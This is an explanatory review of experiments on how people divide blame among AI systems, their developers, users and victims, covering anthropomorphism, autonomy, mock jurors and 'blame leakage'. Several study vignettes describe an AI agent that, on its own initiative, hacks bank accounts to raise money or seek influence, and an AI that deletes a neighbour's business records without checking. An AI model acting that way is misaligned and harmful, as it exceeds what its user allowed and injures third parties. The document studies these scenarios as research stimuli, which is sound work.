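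When participants divided a fixed total of blame, the company's share fell by 6.3 points. Joo used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. Two-tailed tests would give p-values of about 0.08 for the AI's gain and 0.09 for the company's loss, neither significant at the usual 0.05 level. The first study gave some reason to predict a fall for the company, but results on the separate scales had since gone in the opposite direction.

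The company's share also had to fall somewhat because the shares add up to 100%. The AI gained 4.4 points, and if the other parties had given these up in proportion to their shares, the company would have lost 1.4. The remaining 4.9 points of its loss could easily be chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 points if the two groups were of similar size. The programmer's share rose by 2.8 points. If the company, its management team and the programmer are counted together as the maker, their combined share fell from 83.0% to 78.7%. This 4.3-point fall nearly matches the AI's gain because the government's share hardly changed.

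Joo suggests that a fixed total may make people consider the AI's role more carefully, while separate scales make it harder for them to distinguish the parties. That is possible, and the Tony story also differed in explaining what the company, the programmer and the management team did. Still, participants using separate scales did not blame the company less, although they were free to, and that freedom makes their ratings the better test of displacement.

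Joo advises caution because the results depended on how participants recorded blame, and notes that the company always received more blame than the AI. The data also date from January and February 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when fewer people had talked with an AI system.

### A correlation of −0.68

Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of AI anthropomorphism on trust and responsibility*, appear to have found a much stronger shift of blame from maker to machine. They asked 430 people to read six descriptions of an AI home assistant that did a range of good and bad things. The assistant was highly humanlike, slightly humanlike or not humanlike at all. Humanlike descriptions increased blame for the assistant, and participants who held it more responsible tended to hold the company that made it less responsible, with a correlation of −0.68.

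In their abstract, Mello and colleagues do not specify whether participants' ratings had to add up to a fixed total. If they did, the correlation may mean very little. Suppose participants divided responsibility among the AI, its company and its user, and the shares of the AI and the company each had variance σ². The user gets whatever is left, so the variance of the user's share, u², must equal the variance of the other two shares added together. If r is the correlation between the AI's share and the company's, then

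u² = 2σ² + 2rσ², which gives r = u²/(2σ²) − 1.

For r to be −0.68, u² must be 0.64σ², so the standard deviation of the user's share would be 80% of the others', which is not unusual.

A correlation of −0.68 would be remarkable if participants had rated blame for the AI and its developers on separate scales. In the second mushroom experiment, which used separate ratings, the correlation was +0.63. The difference makes it seem more likely that participants in the home assistant study divided a fixed total of blame, although people may also think differently about a home assistant than about an app that identifies mushrooms.

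Even if blame for the AI and blame for the company were measured on separate scales, a negative correlation between them would not show that humanlike design lowered blame for the company. Some people think a machine can't be responsible for anything and hold its company responsible for whatever it does. Others treat the machine as the one that acted. A sample with both groups would show a strong negative correlation even if the descriptions changed nobody's opinion of the company. Mello and colleagues report that humanlike descriptions increased average blame for the AI, but their abstract doesn't mention a fall in blame for the company. Blame for an AI can rise without blame for its company falling, as happened with Tay in Joo's study.

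### Who deserves credit for a painting

A humanlike description can also change how people divide responsibility among the humans involved. In 2018, the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait generated by a machine learning algorithm, for $432,500. All the money went to Obvious, the Paris art collective that selected and printed the image, and none to Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist and programmer whose code Obvious had apparently adapted.

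Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, told participants a similar story about four human parties. A technologist created a learning algorithm, a crowd produced the images it learned from, an artist trained it, and a curator chose the final picture and took it to auction. In some versions the picture sold at a prestigious auction house, and in others it broke copyright law and led to a fine.

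Epstein and colleagues did not vary the description of the AI in their first study, and participants could rate the parties freely. Those who saw the AI as more humanlike held it more responsible, especially when the picture broke the law. They also held the technologist and the crowd behind it more responsible, and held no one less responsible.

A second study described the AI either as a tool the artist used or as an artist in its own right. Participants held the AI more responsible when it was described as an artist. They also held the technologist more responsible and the human artist less, whether the outcome was a sale or a fine. When they divided about $400,000 in rewards or fines among the humans, they again gave more to the technologist and less to the artist.

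The humanlike description increased the responsibility of the technologist, who had written the underlying algorithm, and reduced that of the artist, who had worked most directly with the AI. If only the technologist counts as the maker, this is the opposite of displacement. But the artist also helped make the system by training it, so one of its makers did lose responsibility.

Epstein and colleagues point out that their two descriptions differed in the AI's autonomy as well as in humanlike language. The AI artist acted more independently, which implies that the human artist did less of the work. Participants may have held the human artist less responsible for that reason alone, because autonomy can affect blame whether or not a machine seems human.

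### A robot that seems to have feelings

*Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* suggests that seeing feelings in a machine may also shift responsibility from the user to the machine. In the experiment, 48 people in Japan played a game for money against a person, a small humanlike robot and a computer. In each of ten rounds, both players chose either to ask for more money or to hand it over. If only one asked for more, that player received 100 yen and the other received 20. If both asked, each lost 10 yen, and if neither did, nobody received anything.

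The researchers falsely told participants that past players had earned 500 yen on average. Every participant earned less, and it was unclear whether the participants or their partners were to blame. Participants rated their own responsibility and their partner's, and the researchers subtracted one from the other.

Participants who saw more feeling in the robot held it more responsible relative to themselves (a correlation of 0.34), while those who saw more agency in it held it less responsible (−0.43). The agency result seems to contradict the usual theory, in which an AI's ability to plan is a reason to blame it when it has clearly done something wrong. But here nobody knew who had made the mistake, and a partner that seems good at planning and remembering is a less likely culprit.

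The experiment gives little reason to think that a humanlike body alone makes people hold a machine more responsible. On average, participants rated the robot's responsibility at 3.02 out of 7 and the computer's at 3.10. The correlation between perceived feelings and responsibility was statistically significant for the robot (0.34) but not for the computer (0.28). With only 48 participants, that difference could easily be due to chance.

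The researchers told participants that Osaka University had developed the robot's AI, but did not ask them to rate the university's responsibility. The experiment could therefore detect a shift in responsibility only between the robot and the person playing against it, and does not show whether the university's share changed.

### Trust before and after a mistake

Mello and colleagues argue that AI companies have a perverse incentive to make their products humanlike, because this increases trust while deflecting accountability. Their evidence is more direct for trust than for accountability. They had 309 people interact with a chatbot that used either more or less humanlike language. The more humanlike language increased trust on every measure, including how participants behaved, and the chatbot's emotional attunement statistically accounted for the effect on behaviour.

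Companies may not get this benefit everywhere, though. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement*, found that humanlike design made AI seem more human but affected engagement and trust differently around the world. Tay's hobbies also didn't make Joo's participants like or trust him more than the plain program. The participants had read about an AI that had just done something wrong, which is when a company would most need the protection.

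A humanlike manner may even make a robot's mistakes more damaging. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, studied conversations with a humanoid robot called Pepper. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, fifty men talked face to face with Pepper, which a hidden operator controlled from a script. Half met an expressive version that made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said things like "uh-huh". The others met a motionless version that spoke the same lines.

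Pepper behaved well for two conversations and badly in a third, when it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and defended its advice with bad logic. Trust fell sharply for both the expressive and the motionless versions, and Pepper's influence over participants' choices fell by more than half. With the expressive robot, the loss of trust was more closely linked to whether participants still followed its advice. Activity also rose in brain regions people use to reason about other minds, as did levels of the hormone oxytocin. The researchers think participants treated the expressive robot's errors as a breach of social rules and the motionless robot's more as a technical glitch.

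The brain data alone cannot establish this interpretation, because the same regions are active in other kinds of demanding thought, and the analysis linking brain activity to hormones, trust and behaviour was exploratory. Topoglu and colleagues also measured trust rather than blame, so their study does not show whether participants blamed Pepper or its makers. Still, if users withdraw more cooperation from a charming product when it fails, humanlike design can hurt a company commercially even if it deflects some blame. This harm would be greatest for companies that make unreliable products.

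### Whether people with more AI experience are harder to influence

None of these researchers tested participants' technical knowledge. Joo asked participants how familiar they were with AI, but only to check whether the main results held after controlling for familiarity. They did in the first two studies. This check does not show whether more familiar participants divided blame differently or were less influenced by a name and a hobby.

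Petersen and Almor came closer to testing this in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025). They analysed answers from 122 psychology and linguistics students who had read about Dr. A.I., a language model whose dangerous advice put several people in hospital and killed one. Some students read that Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". Others read that the company had created the model and that the recommendation "was generated by" the model. The students separately rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients from 1 to 100, and rated their own experience with AI on the same scale.

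| Self-rated AI experience | The AI | The company | The patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 59.6 | 70.1 | 45.2 |
| Second quarter | 54.1 | 69.7 | 33.6 |
| Third quarter | 49.9 | 76.8 | 43.8 |
| Highest quarter | 33.8 | 65.9 | 47.3 |

Students with more experience held the AI less responsible (a correlation of −0.29), but there was no sign that they held the company more responsible (−0.03, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.21 to 0.15). This supports half of the common claim that expertise shifts blame from the machine to its maker. Tsumura and Yamada's informed participants assigned more responsibility to both, so the two studies found opposite results for the machine.

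Describing Dr. A.I. as an agent made almost no difference to its average rating (49.9 against 49.1). Less experienced students did hold the AI more responsible when it was described this way, but more experienced students did not. Petersen and Almor conclude that experience makes people less likely to see a machine as human because of such language.

Petersen and Almor also conclude that the agent wording made students of all experience levels hold the company less responsible, with a larger effect among the more experienced. The company's average responsibility rating, however, was higher with the agent wording (72.1) than without it (69.3). They relied on a statistical model instead of the averages because the ratings were very unevenly distributed. But in that model the effect of wording varies with experience, so the main coefficient for wording applies to students with almost no experience,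 not to students in general.

The direction of that coefficient is also uncertain. The coefficients for the company have the same signs as those for the AI, where they mean that inexperienced students gave a higher rating with the agent wording. If Petersen and Almor coded the wording the same way in both models, the agent wording also led inexperienced students to hold the company more responsible. Only experienced students, who best resisted blaming the machine, would then have held the company less responsible. This pattern would fit the averages better.

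Even the most experienced of these students should not be considered experts. Half of the sample rated their experience at 10 or below out of 100, and the scale did not distinguish using AI from knowing how it works. Technical knowledge also may not fully prevent people from responding to AI as if it had a mind. Freire and colleagues suggest that people can respond this way even when they know they are talking to a computer program, and they note that experts also describe AI in human terms. Petersen and Almor did not include computer scientists or tech workers, who they say might respond quite differently from the students in their sample.

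## Who is blamed when an AI agent chooses harmful means

People may blame an AI system because it seems to have acted on its own, even if it has no name or personality. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments about an AI agent, a system that acts towards a goal with little human control. In the basic story, a man called Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". He asks for nothing illegal, but the system decides that the best method is to hack hundreds of bank accounts, and the bank and its customers lose millions of dollars.

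In the first experiment, 50 people rated Henry and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100. They blamed the AI much more than Henry (78.4 against 45). They also saw the AI as more of a cause of the losses (80.4 against 42.2) and better able to foresee them (67.9 against 38.1).

Unlike Henry, the AI acted last, broke the law and picked the method, which could explain this. Of the explanations participants gave for their ratings, 26% mentioned intention or foresight, 20% autonomy and 18% a broken norm.

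### How much the AI decided for itself

Carro and Lagnado next varied the AI's autonomy, using 162 new participants and three versions of the story. In the low-autonomy version, Henry is a malicious user who tells the AI to get money by breaking into the accounts. The medium-autonomy version is the basic story, in which Henry sets the goal and the AI finds the means. In the high-autonomy version, Henry only tells the AI that he has political ambitions and wants to fund a campaign. The AI concludes that money would increase its own influence in society, and hacks the bank without being asked.

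| AI's autonomy | Blame for the AI | Blame for Henry |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 47.5 | 86.8 |
| Medium | 73.8 | 49.7 |
| High | 73.2 | 49.4 |

The AI hacks the same bank in every case, but participants blamed it about 26 points more when it had chosen the method itself. They rated the obedient AI higher as a cause (62.2) than on blame (47.5), which fits the Path Model's separation of causation and blame. Participants blamed Henry less when the AI chose the method, but this is weaker evidence about the effect of autonomy, because he also changes from a criminal into someone who makes a vague request.

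When the AI chose the goal as well as the means, blame did not change further. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about ±11 points for the change in blame for the AI, so a modest effect is still possible.

Participants blamed Henry as much for talking about his ambitions as for asking for money. This is harder to explain, because he had no obvious duty to keep his campaign plans from a chatbot. Some participants may have wanted to blame a human, and Henry was the only one they could rate.

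### The word "autonomous"

In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) varied how autonomous machines seemed in brief accident reports from 24 settings. In one report, a machine moving a sharp metal rod along a production line impales the shoulder of a worker repairing a conveyor belt. Some participants read that the machine was "an autonomous fabrication robot" and others that it was "a fabrication machine". The reports were otherwise identical, including what the people in them did.

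In two experiments with 145 and 143 people, the robot label raised perceived agency by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. It raised blame by 0.29 points in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second. Perceived agency statistically accounted for roughly half of the effect on blame. Participants saw almost no capacity to feel in robots or machines, and the label did not change this. People can therefore blame a machine more without thinking it has feelings.

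The effect is small, and these two experiments cannot fully establish that perceived agency caused the extra blame. Blaming a robot might instead lead people to rate it as more capable of controlling itself. Dawtry and Callan therefore told 282 other people about a military robot with either basic or sophisticated abilities. The sophisticated version had better sensors, tracked targets better and needed less human oversight. In the story, the robot fires its machine gun during a raid, in unclear circumstances, and a girl later dies. Participants saw more agency in the sophisticated robot (4.24 against 3.15) and blamed it more (3.53 against 2.95).

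The additional blame did not reduce blame for the people responsible for using the machines safely. Participants blamed a health and safety manager equally whether an accident involved a "robot" or a "machine". The military robot's sophistication did not significantly change blame for the commanding officer (about 5.0 in both versions) or the operator (4.9 and 4.7). Participants did not rate the programmers, so the experiments cannot show whether the makers were blamed less.

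Autonomous machines can reduce the blame people receive when they reduce how much those people do themselves. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick (2024), in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, found that people blamed users of autonomous vehicles less than human drivers who caused identical harm, and blamed soldiers less for harm caused by robots that had taken over their duties. As the humans became less involved, blame shifted to others. By contrast, changing how an accident report describes a machine does not change a safety manager's duty.

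### Giving the human and the AI the same role

If blame depended only on who made the choice, a person and an AI that did the same thing would be blamed equally. Carro and Lagnado tested this by reversing the roles for 160 new participants. In the reversed stories, the AI either orders Henry to hack the bank, and he obeys, or tells him to generate money, and he chooses hacking himself. The table compares the new participants' ratings with those from the original stories.

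| Role in the story | Blame when Henry had this role | Blame when the AI had this role |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 86.8 | 57.3 |
| Hacked the bank on orders | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Asked only for money | 49.7 | 25.9 |
| Decided to hack the bank and did it | 93.9 | 73.8 |

Henry received at least 20 points more than the AI in every role. The gap was widest, at about 40 points, for following orders. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as much freer to disobey than an AI. Under the Path Model, the AI would then have less capacity to prevent the harm.

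The two columns come from different samples, and participants in the role-reversed experiment were about seven years older on average. But the age difference is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that people treated humans and machines more equally in three studies with 628 participants. In the scenarios, a human and a machine each acted autonomously in settings such as driving, medicine and the military. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, human or machine. Perhaps people apply the same standard once they see a machine as fully independent. That can't explain everything, since people blamed Henry more than the AI even when each had chosen to hack the bank without orders.

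### Adding a careless developer

Participants in Carro and Lagnado's first three experiments could not blame the AI's maker. The fourth experiment added a developer to the low- and medium-autonomy stories and had a final sample of 159 people.

In the low-autonomy story, the developer's own tests had shown that the AI could identify banking systems and suggest ways to attack them. The developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the medium-autonomy story, the developer had not done enough security testing, and experts said more testing could have revealed the problem. Henry also left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping, although the developer expected users to watch it.

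| | Blame for Henry | Blame for the AI | Blame for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low autonomy, no developer | 86.8 | 47.5 | |
| Low autonomy, developer added | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| Medium autonomy, no developer | 49.7 | 73.8 | |
| Medium autonomy, developer added | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |

Participants blamed the developer significantly more than the AI in both stories, although one sentence in the paper's discussion seems to report the reverse for the medium-autonomy story. They also blamed a developer who had not looked for the danger about as much as one who had found it and released the system anyway, even though they thought the latter was much better able to foresee the harm (80.8 against 61.7). The similar blame makes sense if participants thought developers had a duty to test, because ignorance would then be a poor excuse.

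According to the abstract, the developer's presence reduced how far participants saw the user as a cause, but not how far they saw the AI as one. That is only partly right. The paper's main text prints the next experiment's results where these tests should be, but an appendix contains them:

- In the low-autonomy story, adding the developer had no significant effect on ratings of cause or blame, either overall or for Henry or the AI separately.
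- In the medium-autonomy story, there was a significant overall fall in ratings of both cause (p = 0.009) and blame (p = 0.015). Henry's causal rating fell from 50.9 to 38.1 (p = 0.040) and his blame from 49.7 to 36.4 (p = 0.044). The AI's ratings did not fall significantly.

So the claim about the user holds when the AI chose to hack the bank, but not when Henry ordered it. Even in the medium-autonomy story, it is doubtful that the developer's presence reduced blame for Henry more than blame for the AI, because Carro and Lagnado did not find a significant difference between the two falls. Blame for the AI fell by 5.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 5.

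The evidence about Henry has weaknesses too. Both p-values for Henry are close to 0.05, and Carro and Lagnado compared separate samples that had read somewhat different stories. But the grocery trip should have made Henry look worse, so it may have hidden part of the fall.

The developer also changed how likely participants thought the hacking would have been without Henry. In the low-autonomy story, their average rating rose from about 24 to 59 out of 100, perhaps because someone else could have misused such a dangerous system. Yet participants blamed Henry no less, so they apparently did not excuse a criminal just because someone else might have committed the same crime.

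### Whether the developer's blame came from the machine

These ratings are evidence against a simple trade-off in which any blame given to the maker is taken from the machine. In the medium-autonomy story, the developer received 82.2 points of blame, while the combined blame for Henry and the AI fell by fewer than 19 points. In the low-autonomy story, their combined blame did not fall.

Critics of humanlike AI worry that blame will shift from the maker to the machine. The best comparison for this is between the two stories with a developer. Participants blamed the AI 19 points more when it chose the means, but did not blame the developer less. The confidence interval for the change in the developer's blame ranges from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 13.

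This comparison is confounded because Henry is a criminal only in the low-autonomy story, which may have reduced the developer's blame there. The developer is also careless in both stories, and people might judge one who had tested the system thoroughly quite differently.

In their third study, Meier and colleagues did find that blame for one agent reduced blame for the other, whether the agent was human or machine. But the human and machine in that study acted alongside each other, which resembles Henry and the AI more than a machine and its maker. Blaming an AI may do less to excuse its developer, because the AI is the developer's own product.

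An experiment on therapy chatbots also suggests that people connect a machine closely with its maker. In *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado (2025) told 298 people about a patient who harmed herself a few hours after using a mental health service that a clinician had recommended. Some read that she had used a chatbot, and others that she had spoken to a helpline worker. Depending on the version, the chatbot or worker was empathetic, followed a script or was uncaring. Participants rated the chatbot or worker, the clinician and the founder of the service, who had developed the chatbot or trained the worker.

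When Ben was uncaring, participants blamed him much more than the founder who had trained him. They did not rate the chatbot and its developer significantly differently on cause or blame, however caring the chatbot was. They also did not blame the chatbot significantly less than Ben. Across all three parties, participants assigned more blame in the chatbot version, so they seem to have blamed the developer in addition to the chatbot.

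Some participants' explanations fit this closer connection. One wrote that the founder "should have trained the software better before playing with people's lives". Another wrote that a computer program "cannot carry ANY culpability", while a third thought the assistant should have recognised the crisis and used more soothing language. When the chatbot followed a script or was uncaring, participants also thought the developer could foresee the harm better than the chatbot could.

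Qiao and colleagues found no significant difference between blame for the chatbot and blame for its developer, but the study could have missed a fairly large one. Only about 50 people read each version, and the correction for many comparisons raised the t-value needed for significance from the usual 2 to roughly 3.5.

### Splitting the AI into two parts

In their final experiment, Carro and Lagnado explained to 160 participants how AI agents typically work. A large language model interprets the user's instructions and plans the steps, and an "agentic tool" with access to the necessary resources carries them out. Participants then rated Henry and the two parts of the AI.

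| | Blame for Henry | Blame for the language model | Blame for the agentic tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low autonomy | 92.9 | 48.1 | 49.7 |
| Medium autonomy | 28.2 | 69.9 | 79.3 |

In the medium-autonomy story, participants blamed the tool significantly more than the language model (p = 0.039) and considered it more of a cause (78.4 against 68.7). This is odd because the language model directs the tool to hack the accounts. Carro and Lagnado point out that the tool is closer to the harm. The wording may also have contributed, since the story describes the tool as acting "autonomously" when it steals the credentials.

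This experiment also gives some indirect evidence about technical knowledge, because its participants had learned more about how the agent worked than those in the second experiment. In the medium-autonomy story, they blamed the agent's two parts about as much on average (74.6) as participants in the second experiment blamed the undivided AI (73.8), but they blamed Henry much less (28.2 versus 49.7, p < 0.001).

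Carro and Lagnado report that splitting the AI into two parts made participants see it as less of a cause, with its rating falling from 79.5 to 68.7. They say they averaged the ratings of the two parts, but 68.7 is the language model's rating alone. The average is 73.5, so the fall is only about half as large as reported.

The explanation therefore seems to have reduced blame for the user but not for the machine. But the participants again came from separate samples, and having more parties to rate may have changed how they judged Henry. Nobody rated a developer, so the experiment cannot show whether learning how an agent works makes people blame its maker more.

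### When the AI is a teammate

People can also hold a human more responsible because an AI was involved. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people about a two-member team that processes bank loans. In the scenario, an investigation finds the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but does not establish which member caused it. Participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to divide responsibility between a human employee and a teammate, who was either an AI system or another person.

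The employee's share was about 10 points higher when the teammate was an AI rather than a human. In the second experiment, when the team had falsified clients' financial information, participants gave the employee about 65 points with an AI teammate and 51 with a human one. In the last experiment, participants imagined being the employee and still gave themselves more points with an AI teammate (55.6) than with a human one (45.3).

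However, people do not always hold the human mainly responsible. In the first experiment, participants with an AI teammate gave themselves 47.8 points, so the AI received slightly more than half. Participants with a human teammate gave themselves only 40.8 points, assigning more responsibility to their teammate.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to participants seeing the AI as less free to act than a human colleague. In the second experiment, this difference in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 points of a 12.2-point effect. In the fourth experiment, the extent to which participants saw the AI teammate as having a mind explained none of the effect. But participants rated autonomy on the same kind of slider they had just used for responsibility, with the human employee at one end and the AI teammate at the other. They rated mind on an ordinary scale, and only for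 the AI teammate. The shared slider format alone could have made autonomy look more important.

These results and those from the bank-hacking story are both consistent with people assigning more responsibility to whoever seems more autonomous, even though they appear to conflict. Carro and Lagnado's participants read that the AI had chosen by itself to commit a crime. Participants judging the loan team did not know who had made the mistake, so they had to rely on assumptions about how much freedom an AI has at work. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the effect might reverse if people thought the AI had broad authority to act.

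The slider also had no option for the bank or the company that made the AI, so the experiments cannot show whether participants would have preferred to hold that company responsible.

### What knowledge of training and guardrails might change

None of these researchers measured their participants' technical expertise, so its effect on judgements about AI agents is still hypothetical. Knowledge of training and guardrails seems especially likely to matter. In training, a maker shapes a system's behaviour with examples and feedback. Guardrails are limits on what the system may do, such as filters that block dangerous requests.

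Nyilasy and colleagues argue that training data and guardrails restrict an AI's freedom, and that people seem aware that it lacks humanlike autonomy. They did not ask participants about either restriction, but a mock juror in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* reasoned this way, giving an AI system only 20% of the fault for revealing confidential information because "it is up to the deployer to teach it that".

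An expert who thinks like this juror would probably blame the AI less for hacking the bank than a layperson would. The expert might see the choice as a result of how the developer trained the system and what it was allowed to do. Blame for the developer has less room to rise, because ordinary participants already rated it at about 80 out of 100. The difference could be larger in a story that doesn't mention a developer, since a layperson may blame only Henry, while an expert may ask why anyone released a system that could attack a bank.

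Expertise might also change how people judge an AI that obeys a criminal. Carro and Lagnado's participants seem to have partly excused the AI for following orders. Someone who knows that developers can train a system to refuse such orders may see its obedience as a failure of the guardrails and blame the developer more.

But technical knowledge could also make people more sympathetic to a careful developer, because experts know that guardrails can fail despite thorough testing. Lima and colleagues gave their participants only a short message about machine learning, which was too weak to test this.

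A better test would give experts and laypeople the medium-autonomy story and randomly vary whether the developer had built and tested guardrails against hacking. If experts are better at judging what a developer could have prevented, this detail should change how much they blame the developer more than it changes how much laypeople do. Ratings in Carro and Lagnado's experiments typically had a standard deviation of about 30 points, so researchers would need about 280 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the effect on experts and the effect on laypeople.

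The same participants could also rate how much they blame the language model and the agentic tool. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the tool more, but experts should blame the language model more if they give more weight to the part that planned the hacking.

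## Mock jurors who could no longer blame the AI system

An AI system can't pay damages, so jurors who blame one must eventually decide who will pay. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (November 2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues had 199 people in the United States divide the fault for a harm three times. Participants first divided it among the victim, the AI system, the AI's user and its deployer. They divided it again without the AI after learning that the AI could bear no legal fault, and a third time after learning how their percentages would determine who paid.

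The second stage helps show whether people who blame "the AI" really mean its maker. If they do, they should shift the AI's share of the blame to the company behind it when they can no longer blame the AI. Most of the time, at least some of that share went to the victim or the user instead.

### Four lawsuits over $100,000

Each participant read two of four stories about a victim who lost $100,000 and sued the user and the deployer of an AI system called GenAIZ. The table shows how often participants assigned any fault to the AI in the first stage.

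| Story | What happened | Divisions giving the AI some fault |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to GenAIZ. The company trains GenAIZ on it, and strangers retrieve long excerpts. | 39.6% |
| Data loss | A restaurant owner asks GenAIZ to fix his slow website. It deletes his neighbour's business records from their shared server. | 37.1% |
| Fake kidnapping | A fan clones an influencer's voice and shares the recordings. A scammer uses one to trick her husband, but nobody knows whether GenAIZ made that one. | 15.6% |
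| Weight-loss plan | A man with kidney disease follows GenAIZ's diet and a friend's advice to fast. The fasting damages his kidneys. | 9.5% |

In every story, the same company developed and deployed GenAIZ, so the experiment cannot show how jurors would divide fault between, for example, a hospital and the firm that built its software.

Participants first learned what counted as "legally relevant fault". An act qualified only if a reasonably careful party would not have done it, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and harm of that kind was foreseeable. A surgeon who operates with unwashed hands and fatally infects a patient meets all three conditions. Participants had to answer practice questions correctly before continuing. Of the 312 people who opened the survey, 94 gave up.

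Nguyen and colleagues required their mock jurors to have at least a bachelor's degree, so the sample was better educated than a typical jury. The degree could be in any subject, and the study did not measure technical background, so the results cannot show whether people who understand AI divide fault differently.

### Giving the AI a share of the fault

About 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one of their two stories (95% confidence interval 29.5% to 42.6%), and 25% of all the fault divisions gave it a share. Participants blamed GenAIZ much more often when it had clearly done something harmful itself. Some still blamed it in the weight-loss story, where the victim's doctor had testified that the AI's diet was safe. This is not easily explained by the Path Model, in which blame requires a causal contribution.

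Participants disagreed about how far GenAIZ acted independently of the company. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting the files "without checking with anyone first" and put no separate blame on the company, which "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Critics of humanlike AI fear that people will shift blame from companies to AI in this way, but GenAIZ had no personality. Another participant gave it 35% of the fault but wrote that it could delete files only "if the parameters from the deployer allow it to".

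People can assign a share of fault to an AI without seeing it as an agent. In *Dividing Responsibility*, Votruba (2020) asked people to divide responsibility for a crash in which a speeding driver hit a stalled bus in fog. Those who considered the driver negligent still gave the road and weather an average of 14.9%, and luck 2.6%. People will evidently assign responsibility to something mindless if it is one of the options. The mock jurors had stricter instructions, though, and some applied them to the AI. One wrote that "the developer and the AI both showed lack of care".

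Participants who saw more of a mind in AI were hardly more inclined to blame GenAIZ. The fault they assigned to it correlated at 0.12 with perceived agency (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.25) and at 0.11 with perceived experience (−0.04 to 0.26), well below the correlations in Joo's first study. But Nguyen and colleagues had asked about the minds of AI systems that participants used in daily life, such as ChatGPT, and had told them to ignore the ones in the stories. A participant might think that ChatGPT has little ability to plan but that GenAIZ, which worked out for itself which files to delete, has more.

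The ratings had other weaknesses. The agency score combined only two questions, about planning and self-control, and had a reliability of 0.60 (1 would be perfect). Two-thirds of participants rated AI's capacity for both pain and pleasure at zero, which left little variation to correlate with other measures. The result is evidence against a strong link between blame and general beliefs about AI's mind, but it provides little evidence about whether blame is linked to beliefs about the particular machine on trial.

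### Where the AI's share went

Three participants divided the fault for the leaked manuscript identically at first, then differently once they could no longer blame the AI.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First division (all three) | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A's second division | 10% | 55% | 35% | |
| Juror B's second division | 12% | 47% | 41% | |
| Juror C's second division | 25% | 30% | 45% | |

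Juror A gave the AI's 15 points to the deployer. Juror B scaled up the other three parties' shares proportionally to total 100%, writing that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility". Juror C blamed the victim and the user more and reduced the deployer's share below its original 40%, even though the facts of the case had not changed.

Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for blame that moves from the AI to the victim or the user instead of to the deployer. They measure it in two ways. Absolute leakage is the total increase in the victim's share (V) and the user's share (U) between the first and second divisions:

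absolute leakage = (V₂ − V₁) + (U₂ − U₁).

This is 0 points for Juror A, 8 for Juror B and 25 for Juror C.

Proportional leakage is the amount by which the victim's and user's shares exceed what they would have been if everyone had kept the same proportions. If the AI originally had a% of the fault, a party with a share of s would then have 100s/(100 − a), so

proportional leakage = (V₂ − 100V₁/(100 − a)) + (U₂ − 100U₁/(100 − a)).

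With a = 15, the proportional shares are 11.8% for the victim, 47.1% for the deployer and 41.2% for the user. Juror B's leakage is then zero apart from rounding, and Juror C's is still about 17 points. Juror A's is about −8 points because Juror A assigned the deployer more than its proportional share.

The next table shows how often blame leaked among the divisions that had given the AI some fault. An increase counted only if it exceeded both one point and a tenth of the AI's original share.

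| Who gained blame | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Only the victim | 23 | 10 |
| Only the user | 31 | 13 |
| Both | 17 | 3 |
| Total | 71 of 97 (73%) | 26 of 95 (27%) |

The second total leaves out two divisions that had given the AI all the fault, since these had no proportions to preserve.

The two percentages differ so much because jurors who divide blame as Juror B did count as leaking blame on the absolute measure but not on the proportional one. Juror B moved more than half of the AI's 15 points to the victim and the user but did not change how the three remaining parties compared. At least 43 divisions of blame showed leakage only on the absolute measure.

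The absolute measure is right if the AI's fault belongs to its deployer, much as an employer is responsible for an employee's mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues present arguments for this position but don't endorse it. Someone who thought the fault was the AI's own would have good reason to keep the other parties' shares in the same proportion to each other. This is also the usual rule in American law when a party at fault cannot pay. In the California case *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, the court raised shares of 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%.

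The 27% figure is therefore better evidence that removing the AI changed how people judged the humans and the company. Even this figure may be too high, because people tend to give round numbers. In Votruba's study, only 35 of 165 participants gave the driver a percentage that was not a multiple of ten, and 29 of those 35 chose a multiple of five.

Suppose a juror in the manuscript case wants to keep the original proportions but uses only multiples of five. The proportional shares round to 10, 45 and 40, which leaves five points to assign. If the juror gives them to the victim or the user, the division counts as leakage. Giving them to the victim produces 15, 45 and 40, the same result as splitting the AI's 15 points equally among the other three.

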